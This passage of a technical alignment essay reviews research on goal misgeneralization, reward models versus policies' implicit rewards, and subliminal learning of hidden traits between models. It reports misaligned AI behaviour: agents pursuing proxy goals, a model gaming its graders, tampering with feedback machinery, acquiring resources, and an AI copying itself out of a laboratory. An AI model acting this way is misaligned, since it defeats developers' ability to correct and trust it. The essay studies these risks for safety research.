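The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chose its moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward would follow from the current state. Training used these estimates to calculate advantages. The reward came from the game, so the critic wasn't a reward model, but like a reward model's scoring head, it turned the network's features into a single value. According to the paper's appendix, the actor and critic were separate feedforward networks on top of one shared convolutional network. They therefore shared more than a typical reward model and policy do, since those are two copies of a checkpoint whose weights diverge as soon as training starts.

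Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no significant difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent passed through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right rather than to stay at the wall, which the critic had learned to value.

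So two readouts can generalize differently even when they share most of their network and train on the same episodes. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, and warn that a policy could fail in this way even if its critic learned the right values.

This result may not apply directly to language models, for two reasons. First, the actor and critic had different jobs, so different features were useful to each. Moving right was a good choice almost everywhere in training, whereas the expected reward depended on how near the end was. (A reward model and a policy also have different jobs, as one scores finished answers and the other chooses the next token.) Second, the critic showed no sensitivity to the coin, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the shared network has a strong feature for the intended goal.

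### A language model as judge of a maze agent

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried to correct the cheese-seeking mouse with a judge that shared no features with it. They interrupted the agent's training after two-thirds of its 75 million steps and gave GPT-4 samples of its behaviour. 80% of GPT-4's responses included the point that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location. The researchers then recorded 158 of the agent's attempts at mazes with cheese in random places and used GPT-4 to compare them in 1,800 pairs. Because GPT-4 tended to favour whichever attempt came second, they had it judge each pair in both orders.

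A small convolutional reward model trained on these preferences supplied the reward for the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes. The experiment tested ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear. When the cheese was placed randomly, agents trained with the new reward did better than those trained with the ordinary reward for seven of the sizes and equally well for the other three. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the mazes itself, but it was right 77% of the time about whether a route reached the cheese.

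A judge can therefore improve a policy's goal without sharing any features with it. The smallest region gives the most informative result. There, the cheese was always in the corner, and the new reward brought no improvement, as the single-number argument predicts. The reward model had learned from mazes in which the cheese and the corner were in different places, but in the agent's own training mazes it had no basis for scoring the two goals differently. But the agent had no pretrained concept of cheese, so the result doesn't show whether such a concept would have favored one goal over the other.

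### What reward strengthens

Another argument concerns how reward changes a policy. In policy-gradient training, reward mainly strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, so the reward function need not describe what the trained agent will want. If someone rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the computations that recognize rubbish and reach for it grow stronger. If the room also happens to have blue walls, there is no particular reason for the robot to start pursuing them.

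Training selects for agents that earn high reward, but this doesn't determine which goal they learn, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object in the room, every agent that reaches the target also reaches the red object.

On this account, the policy's goal depends on which of its own features influenced its choices when it wrote high-scoring answers. Pretraining might then help, because reward would strengthen whatever use the model already makes of its accuracy feature. But reward would equally strengthen any feature for confident style that contributed to the same answer. (Pretraining may also give a model thoughts about its own reward for training to strengthen, which raises the separate problem of reward-seeking.)

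Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which features agents learn to pursue in such cases. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Training did not require consistent preferences between these objects, but a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, so it is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn to pursue.

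The order of training also mattered, because agents continued to value features of their first target after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about what was new in the second target. These agents had no pretraining, but if language models behave similarly, a policy's goal depends partly on which features earlier training stages rewarded. That earlier training could favour either accuracy or a proxy.

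### Learned values and knowledge of what developers want

In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes makes a related argument about agents that plan ahead. He points out that they generally judge a plan with a *learned value function*, a network trained to predict future reward, because the true reward arrives only after they act. Training makes this function approximate the reward on familiar plans, but the two diverge on new ones. His example is a person who avoids an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond positively to the drug, but the person decides using learned values, which count against trying it. Trying the drug would update those values, but for some plans, such as an AI copying itself out of a laboratory, updating the values afterward would be too late.

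Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that learn as he thinks the brain does. A present-day language model doesn't have to use a separate value function to answer a question. He still identifies an important gap, because a reward model that would give a bad plan a low score can't stop the plan unless someone runs the model beforehand. He also argues that when rewards are based only on outward behaviour, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying, which is the single-number argument applied to cases the grader misses.

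Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider pretrained models fine-tuned with RLHF, the setting in which the shared-backbone argument should be strongest. They expect policies to learn the goals most consistently correlated with reward, and give three reasons why some of these would be unwanted. First, human graders may make the same mistakes across many tasks, which would reward being convincing over being truthful. Unlike the other two, this reason requires the rewards to be wrong. Second, a policy may come to care about the machinery that delivers its feedback. This could happen under any reward function, because tampering with the machinery can earn a high score whatever the task. Third, some unwanted goals may be useful on almost every task, as acquiring resources often is. Such a goal is hard to remove by training on more varied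 tasks, because those tasks may reward it too.

Like Hubinger, they argue that a capable model may understand its developers' goals without adopting them. As evidence, they cite models that did worse at the intended task as they grew more capable, because they got better at the task the developers had specified. This is good evidence that a model's goals can differ from what it knows its developers want when the reward is wrong, but weaker evidence about a correct reward that fits several goals. They also explain why greater ability doesn't always correct a wrong goal. If an agent plans by predicting outcomes and then scoring them, better predictions make it more effective at pursuing whatever scores highly, even if that is the wrong goal.

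### The reply that game agents had no concepts to draw on

Defenders of the shared-backbone argument can object that the CoinRun agent is a poor proxy for a language model. The agent started with random weights, so it had to learn to recognize coins and to navigate at the same time, and running right was easier to learn. A pretrained language model already has a feature for accuracy when reward training begins. This is a strong objection to using the game results to predict what a language model will learn, but it doesn't affect the single-number argument, which applies whatever the policy already knows.

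*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the sphere game described earlier, contains the best early counterexample, though most of its cases involve agents without pretraining. In one of these, an agent trained on 25-step episodes learned to gather shields against monsters, which were nearly always present during those steps. In longer episodes, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone, even though only apples earned reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't make this mistake.

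Another case used Gopher, a pretrained DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt described a computer system that asks for the value of any unknown variable in an expression and then gives the result. Ten worked examples followed, each with exactly two unknowns. When an expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the right number of values, though its arithmetic was sometimes wrong. When there were no unknowns, it tended to ask a question anyway. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and, after the user replied, correctly answered 8. It behaved as if its goal was to ask at least one question before answering.

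Pretraining had surely taught Gopher that 6 is a number, and the prompt stated the rule, so the case shows that a model can have the relevant concepts and still follow a proxy that fits its examples. But this is only a partial answer to the objection, because nobody trained Gopher with rewards on this task and its weights didn't change. A model built to continue text may reasonably have continued the pattern of the ten examples. Reward training involves far more examples and could have penalized needless questions.

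Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting despite training meant to make it harmless. They couldn't tell whether this was goal misgeneralization, since labelers had put helpfulness first and some may have preferred such answers. They add that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples give little idea of how common it is.

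Fine-tuning experiments address the objection more directly, because they change the weights of pretrained models. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training data. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that the copies performed almost identically on ordinary test questions. On harder questions in which the two sentences used the same words, some copies relied on syntax and did fairly well, while others largely ignored word order and failed badly.

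Image models have shown a similar split. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), copies of a pretrained network learned to tell whether two shapes were the same, with only the order of the training data varying between copies. In the two best-performing set-ups, one or two of the five copies still did much worse than the rest on unfamiliar images. If copies trained on the same task can diverge this much, a reward model and a policy trained on different tasks could too.

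But a common starting point has some effect. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared fine-tuned models from the same pretraining run with models from different runs. Pairs from the same run agreed slightly more often on ordinary test examples, by 1–2% on average, and the difference was larger on unfamiliar data. Ngo and colleagues also mention that InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and then followed instructions in French. Here a pretrained model extended the intended behaviour to a new setting, as the optimistic view predicts.

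### Where the two cases part

Both sides can accept that a policy built from the reward model's starting weights probably has the intended concept. They differ on five points about whether it will act on it:

- Whether a scoring head and a text generator on the same backbone generalize alike. The CoinRun actor and critic didn't, but their shared network may never have had a useful feature for the coin.
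- How much a judge's scores convey to a policy that began as the same model. They can't separate goals that would earn identical scores, but a policy that writes varied answers may leave few such goals.
- Which pretrained features training selects when several fit the rewards. The intended concept needs to be easier to use than its proxies, or the training data need to separate them.
- What longer training favours. It exposes more of the cases in which a proxy fails, but it also gives the policy more opportunity to learn its grader's mistakes.
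- What changes when judge and policy use the same weights throughout. Updates that improve the judging then alter the policy directly, so a score is no longer the only thing that passes between them.

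## Whether a scoring head and a text generator on one backbone generalize alike

Pretrained language models allow a fairer test of this question than the CoinRun agent, whose network may never have had a useful feature for the coin. A language model can score an answer with an added scoring head or by the probability it assigns to generating that answer. Researchers can train both scores on the same comparisons from the same starting weights. If a concept in the backbone were equally available to both, the two scores should rank new answers alike. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two scores in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* and found that the rankings often differ.

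### Two scores from one language model

The *explicit reward* is an ordinary reward model's score, which a linear head computes from the hidden state $h(x,y)$ at the end of the answer:

$$r_{\text{ex}}(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$$

The *implicit reward* needs no added head. It compares the probability that the trained model $\pi$ gives an answer with the probability that the starting model $\pi_0$ gave it:

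$$r_{\text{im}}(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. The name "reward" comes from the closed-form optimum given earlier. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x),$$

and the last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that this rearrangement works for any policy that is optimal for the KL-penalized objective under some reward function. A policy trained on a reward model's scores therefore has an implicit reward too, and at the optimum it ranks answers exactly as the reward model does.

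Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula to avoid building a separate reward model. It puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO is convenient for the test because the two kinds of model then differ only in how they compute the score.

### How one comparison changes the score of an unseen answer

Suppose training takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. To see how this step affects another answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$, we freeze the backbone so that only the scoring head or the language-modeling head can change.

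The gradient of the loss contains a factor $g = \sigma\big(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)\big)$, the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The gradient of the explicit reward with respect to $w$ is just the hidden state, so the step changes the head by

$$\Delta w = \eta g\,\big(h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big)$$

and the score of the unseen answer by

$$\Delta r_{\text{ex}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta g\; h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big).$$

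An unseen answer's score rises if its hidden state aligns better with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's. The words affect the score only through the hidden state. If the backbone represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes", rewarding one raises the score of the other.

The language-modeling head has a separate row of weights $U_v$ for each token $v$. After some context $c$, the log-probability of the token is

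$$\log \pi(v \mid c) = U_v \cdot h(c) - \log \sum_{v'} \exp\big(U_{v'} \cdot h(c)\big).$$

Raising this log-probability moves the row for $v$ toward $h(c)$ and moves every other row away from it, in proportion to that token's current probability. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the effect on an unseen answer is a sum over pairs of positions:

$$\Delta r_{\text{im}}(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta g \lambda^2 \Big[\sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}(y^+)\, h(\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\cdot h(x,y^+_{<l}) - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}(y^-)\, h(\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\cdot h(x,y^-_{<l})\Big]$$

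Here $\bar y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before its $k$-th token. The similarity of hidden states still matters, but each similarity now has a coefficient that depends on the tokens:

$$\rho_{kl}(y) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x,y_{<l}) - \pi(y_l \mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k}) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(v \mid x,y_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is positive for matching tokens, but it can be negative for different ones, especially when each would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "sure" and "certainly" 40% each and spreads the rest thinly over many words. The coefficient is then about $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52$ for "sure" with itself and $-0.48$ for "sure" with "certainly". Making "sure" more likely makes "certainly"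 less likely, because only one of them can fill the same place in the sentence.

### A case with four possible answers

In a small invented case, hidden states have two dimensions, and the first encodes agreement. A prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the only possible answers are four single tokens. People chose "yes" over "no", while "certainly" and "nope" never appeared in training. The scoring head starts at zero, the hidden state of the prompt alone is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are both 1. All the scores start at zero, so $g = 0.5$. One training step gives these results:

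| Answer | Hidden state after the answer | Explicit reward | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| no (rejected) | (−1, 0.5) | −1.0 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.63 |
| certainly (unseen) | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.13 |
| nope (unseen) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The scoring head moves to $(1, 0)$, where it measures agreement, so it immediately ranks "certainly" above "nope". In the language-modeling head, the row for "yes" moves toward the prompt's hidden state and the row for "no" moves away from it. The rows for "certainly" and "nope" don't move, because the effects of the chosen and rejected answers on them cancel. Both tokens therefore lose probability in the same proportion, and their implicit rewards stay equal.

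However long training continues on the same comparison, "certainly" remains exactly twice as likely as "nope", as it was in the starting model. The policy's preference for the agreeing word comes entirely from pretraining and would be the same if people had chosen "no".

Razin and colleagues' Theorem 2 generalizes this case. Its assumptions are:

- The backbone is frozen, so training changes only the scoring head or the language-modeling head.
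- Every answer in the training set is one token long.
- Both kinds of model are able to rank every training pair correctly.
- Training uses gradient descent with a learning rate below $2\min(\lambda^{-2},1)/B^2$, where $B$ is the length of the longest hidden state in the training data, and $\pi_0$ is the model at the start of training.

Under these conditions, both models eventually rank every training pair correctly. On pairs of single tokens that never appeared as training answers, the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 at every step, with ties counted as half right. This is true for any prompt, however well the backbone represents the concept. The explicit reward eventually ranks a pair correctly if the *max-margin separator* does. That separator is the smallest weight vector that scores each chosen training answer at least 1 above the rejected one.

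The guarantee for the explicit reward depends on how good the separator is. In the earlier calculation with accuracy and style, the smallest weights that fit the data gave style four fifths of the score. A scoring head can therefore extend a proxy to new wording as smoothly as it extends the intended concept.

The first assumption also blocks a route by which the text generator might learn the concept. If the backbone can change, preferring "yes" to "no" also pushes the prompt's hidden state in the direction $U_{\text{yes}} - U_{\text{no}}$. This changes the log-odds of "certainly" over "nope" by a positive multiple of

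$$(U_{\text{certainly}} - U_{\text{nope}})\cdot(U_{\text{yes}} - U_{\text{no}}).$$

Pretraining probably gives words of agreement similar rows, which would make the product positive and improve the implicit ranking. How much this helps is an empirical question, and Razin and colleagues trained every weight in their experiments.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The simplest experiment, which closely follows the invented case, used prompts from the Persona dataset that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: never". They used 80 prompts to train explicit and implicit versions of four models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to prefer agreement. Both versions then always ranked the original agreeing answers above the disagreeing ones,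 including on 40 new prompts.

The researchers next replaced the sentences with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, nearly reversing the ranking. Other learning rates and values of $\lambda$ gave similar results.

The 2% accuracy is much worse than the theorem's 50%, and the choice of sentences may have contributed. Two of the four original disagreements began with "My judgement", and both paraphrased agreements began with "My response", so training that made "My" a less likely opening would have counted against the agreeing paraphrases. This would be a good example of reliance on tokens, but with so few sentences the exact figure means little. It matters more that the implicit reward failed even though the starting model represented agreement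 well enough for the explicit reward to rank the same paraphrases.

A larger experiment used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained one set on 2,000 comparisons of general chat answers from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. They also trained a third kind of scorer, a prompted judge. It processes the question and answer, followed by a request to verify the answer, and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes". The table shows the average accuracy of each:

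| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Chat | New wording | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.666 |
| Chat | New subject | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.616 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| Mathematics | New wording | 0.988 | 0.515 | 0.918 |
| Mathematics | New subject | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.563 |

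The chat models were tested on new wording that GPT-4.1 produced by paraphrasing the test answers and translating them into French and Spanish. The explicit reward beat the implicit reward on the paraphrases in every run. Its advantage was smaller on the translations, at three points in French and five in Spanish. The explicit reward also lost accuracy when the wording changed.

Results on new subjects, however, favour the implicit reward. After training on chat, it scored 0.737 on the mathematics questions in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the explicit reward scored 0.513, close to chance. The implicit reward also scored higher on code, 0.830 against 0.754, and the two were level on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, the implicit reward scored 0.740 on code and the explicit reward 0.604. The text generator's probabilities can therefore rank answers usefully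 in a new subject where the scoring head fails. Razin and colleagues don't know why, and leave open whether the implicit reward is consistently better under some conditions.

RewardBench mathematics is a new subject for the models trained on chat, but only new wording for the models trained on mathematics. Yet the implicit reward scored 0.737 on it after training on chat and only 0.515 after training on mathematics. This complicates the division between wording and subject, because the more closely related training data led to the lower score. The result fits the view that the implicit reward had learned the surface features of the RewardMATH solutions.

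Razin and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the gap, using the largest Llama model. The first was that the explicit reward depends only on the hidden state after the whole answer, whereas the implicit reward depends on hidden states along the way. But an explicit reward that averaged all of the answer's hidden states behaved much like the ordinary one. The second was that the implicit reward divides by the starting model's probabilities. But the gap remained when the researchers left these out and ranked answers by the trained model's own log-probability, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, so the log-ratio doesn't explain the implicit reward's weakness.

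The prompted judge provides perhaps the most useful result for policies and judges that share weights. It uses the same kind of language-modeling head as the text generator, yet it generalized much like the explicit reward, including perfect accuracy on the Persona paraphrases. The type of head therefore can't fully explain the difference in generalization. A judge processes the finished answer and then always uses the same few output tokens, so training on one wording can help with another. The generator has to connect the concept to each word it might write. A model could therefore learn to recognize accurate answers in any wording but to write them in only some.

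*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalize across diverse preferences, found a similar weakness. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B model averaged 55.4, while two explicit reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 68.0 and 64.7. The comparison is rough because the models were trained on different data.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, attribute more of the problem to the training target. Ordinary training constrains only the total of the log-ratios over a whole answer, so many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit equally well. They instead trained the log-ratio to predict, at every point in a solution, whether the final answer would be correct. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised the score on ProcessBench, which tests the ability to locate errors in reasoning, from 27.8 for a DPO-trained implicit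 reward to 39.1. Policies trained with the improved reward also did better. A generator's probabilities can thus encode more of an evaluation if it is trained to evaluate each step, though this experiment tested correctness in reasoning, not broader values.

Some traits from pretraining, including the value biases that Christian and colleagues found in reward models, appear in both kinds of score without any such effort.

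### Verifying without generating

A common explanation for the weaker implicit reward is that a text generator has to find solutions, which is often harder than checking them. Raising the implicit reward of correct answers means making the model more likely to write them, so a model that can't learn to write correct answers may also be unable to learn an implicit reward that identifies them.

Razin and colleagues show that a model's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the model rarely generates a correct answer. If we multiply the starting model's probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\lambda}$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, every correct answer has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. But the total probability of a correct answer has grown by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\lambda}$,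 so it may still be tiny.

This construction is the optimal policy when correct answers earn a reward of $\delta$ and all others earn 0. So a policy can reach the optimum exactly, and its implied ranking can match a perfect reward model everywhere, while it almost never writes a correct answer. A weaker KL penalty or a larger reward raises the factor.

Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but computer scientists believe finding one is hard in general. The researchers trained explicit and implicit versions of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 1,000 graphs with ten vertices. On 200 new graphs, the explicit reward distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones 98.0% of the time, and the implicit reward did so 99.3% of the time. The implicit model produced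 no valid cycles when the researchers asked it to write one for each training and test graph.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Ten vertices have 3,628,800 possible orderings, and 20 of them describe any given cycle, because it can start anywhere and run in either direction. If a graph has only one cycle, a model that wrote random orderings would find it about once in 181,000 attempts. With $\delta/\lambda = 5$, perfect verification would require that chance to increase by a factor of about 148, to roughly one in 1,200.

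In this experiment, the model cannot write a correct answer because it lacks the skill. A model's completions and judgments can also conflict on simple facts. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2-2B by having it complete a sentence and, separately, judge the completion. The likeliest next word after "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It classified poodles as mammals but was comparatively unlikely to write "mammal" after "A poodle is a kind of". Across many examples, the correlation between completion scores and judgment scores was 0.76 for categories of this kind and 0.58 for synonyms in context.

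They then trained the generator to rank answers the way the same model's judgments did. For categories, the correlation between the two rose to 0.87 and the generator became more accurate. For synonyms, the correlation fell to 0.47 and the judgments themselves got worse. Training the judgments to follow the generator instead raised the correlation on both tasks.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, and a good judge should accept both, but a good generator may well name helium far more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this by comparing how likely the model is to give an answer when asked for a correct one and when asked for an incorrect one. Let $p_G$ and $p_{G'}$ be these two probabilities, and $p_V$ the probability that the model judges the answer correct. For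 an idealized agent with consistent beliefs, they prove that

$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}} \cdot q,$$

where $q$ compares how readily the agent would choose that answer as an incorrect one, if it believed it to be wrong, and as a correct one, if it believed it to be right. When frequency affects both choices equally, $q$ is about 1, and the corrected generator score should match the judgment.

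Language models aren't such agents, but training them toward this relationship raised the correlation between generator and judge by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method on tests of instruction-following, programming and knowledge of categories. It also made the generator better at separating correct from incorrect answers, by up to 7.3 points, without making the judge worse. The training included some answers labeled correct or incorrect, so the gains don't come from the model's own judgments alone.

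The gap may also depend on how capable the models are. In *UQ* (2025), a test built from unsolved questions, models' ability to validate other models' answers grew faster than their ability to answer. But such comparisons need a suitable baseline. If only 10% of the statements that users propose are false, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so *The Future of Facts* (2026) counts only accuracy above that level.

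### Policies that learn from a reward model's scores

Razin and colleagues' implicit models learned from fixed sets of comparisons. A policy in RLHF instead writes its own answers, and a reward model scores each one, so words missing from the reward model's comparisons may still appear in the policy's training. This could make a large difference in the four-answer case.

Suppose the policy starts from the original probabilities and trains on the explicit rewards in the first table. The average score of its answers is

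$$0.4(1) + 0.3(-1) + 0.2(0.9) + 0.1(-0.8) = 0.2.$$

With the same step size, the policy gradient adds $\pi(v)\,(r(v) - 0.2)$ to each token $v$'s logit, its score before conversion into a probability. "Certainly" gains 0.14 and "nope" loses 0.10, so they are no longer tied after the first step. The reward model generalized from "yes" to "certainly", and the policy learned this because it sometimes wrote "certainly". But the update is proportional to the token's current probability, so a word that the policy writes once in a million answers gets almost no correction, and the limits in Razin and colleagues' theorem become relevant again.

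Their experiments are therefore good evidence that two readouts of one backbone can generalize differently, but they don't measure how well a policy follows the reward model used to train it. Nobody trained a policy on an explicit reward and then compared the policy's implied rankings with the reward's rankings on paraphrases or new subjects.

Earlier evidence on finished policies is indirect. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a policy assigns a higher probability to the answer people preferred than to the one they rejected. Unlike the implicit reward, this measure doesn't divide by the starting model's probabilities. Most of the preference-trained models they tested, including the RLHF-trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60% on common datasets.

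Perfect training should have done much better. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y^+$, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, which is large enough to reverse most of the starting model's rankings. On one dataset, the formula gave Llama 2 7B Chat a median ideal accuracy of 97% over a range of values of $\lambda$, after a correction for answer length. The model's actual accuracy was 53%. Across four models, with and without the length correction, the gap between ideal and actual accuracy ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

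Chen and colleagues also explain how DPO's implicit reward can rank a pair of answers correctly while the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. Suppose the rejected answer starts out $e^{20}$ times as likely as the preferred one, a gap that long answers can easily have, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly as soon as the loss falls below its starting value of 0.69, but the preferred answer becomes the likelier one only when the loss falls below 0.13. In their DPO training runs, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly had switched by the time the held-out loss was lowest.

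Ranking accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of what a policy writes, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The policy may almost never produce either answer in a pair. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and the policy's win rate against another model rose together, but later they moved in opposite directions. The public datasets may also reflect different preferences from those used to train Llama and Gemma. Still, the results show that the formula for the optimum poorly predicts how real policies rank answers, even ordinary ones.

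The reward model can also fail on the policy's answers. Lambert and Calandra warned in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) that developers train the reward model and the policy on separate objectives, then assume that progress on one carries over to the other. In *It Takes Two* (2024), Lu, Shen and colleagues tested a reward model and a policy that both came from LLaMA2-7B. They collected answers to 1,000 questions from two policies of different quality and asked people which answer was better. Their best reward model disagreed with people about 35% of the time, even though it did well on standard comparisons. When they removed the questions that caused disagreement and repeated the reinforcement learning, they got a better policy.

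A 35% mismatch means 65% agreement, which falls within the 60–75% range that Lambert and Calandra give as the typical maximum accuracy of reward models on held-out preference data. The result therefore doesn't show a special conflict between this reward model and its policy. But starting from the same weights as the policy evidently didn't make the reward model unusually good at judging the policy's answers.

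## What a judge's scores pass on to a policy that began as the same model

A judge's scores can't determine which of two equally rewarded goals a policy pursues. But they can carry information about the judge that is unrelated to the quality of an answer, and a policy that began as the same model seems especially sensitive to it. The evidence comes from *subliminal learning*, in which one model acquires a trait of another by training on data that contain no mention of the trait.

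### Subliminal learning and its theorem

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In one experiment, they told a *teacher* model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a *student* on the numbers alone. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the student sometimes took on the teacher's trait, even writing "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in models of the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 class and also in Qwen2.5-7B, but not in tests where the teacher and student were initialized independently.

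Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why a common start matters. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, reduce its core to the first training step. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start and $\Delta$ the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On the student's training data, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $M\Delta$, where $M$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step that narrows this gap moves the student in the direction $M^\top M\Delta$, and

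$$\Delta \cdot M^\top M \Delta = \|M\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly toward it whenever the change affects the outputs. If $\Delta$ was a gradient step that strengthened a preference for cats, imitating the teacher on any subject either strengthens that preference in the student or leaves it unchanged. If the student starts from different weights, the two copies of $M$ in the formula are different matrices, and the guarantee no longer holds.

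The theorem covers only the first step. To see what happens afterward, Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated one of Cloud's smaller experiments. The network had ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on digits using only the ten outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the extra outputs receive no training of their own and change only because the backbone beneath them does, so they can carry information about what the backbone has learned.

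The student's updates pointed toward better digit classification on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine with that direction was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

How much a student picks up from its teacher also depends on what the student can observe. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. A very small fully connected network passed on about 41% of the confusion, wider ones passed on less, and convolutional networks passed on essentially none. A judge's score gives the policy even less information, since it is one number for a whole answer.

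### Preference labels from a biased judge

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teacher's text with a judge's choices. The policy, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge, a second copy of the same model, scored each sequence by its log-likelihood when the judge was told it loved a certain animal, minus its log-likelihood under a neutral instruction. The highest- and lowest-scoring sequences became the chosen and rejected answers for fine-tuning or DPO.

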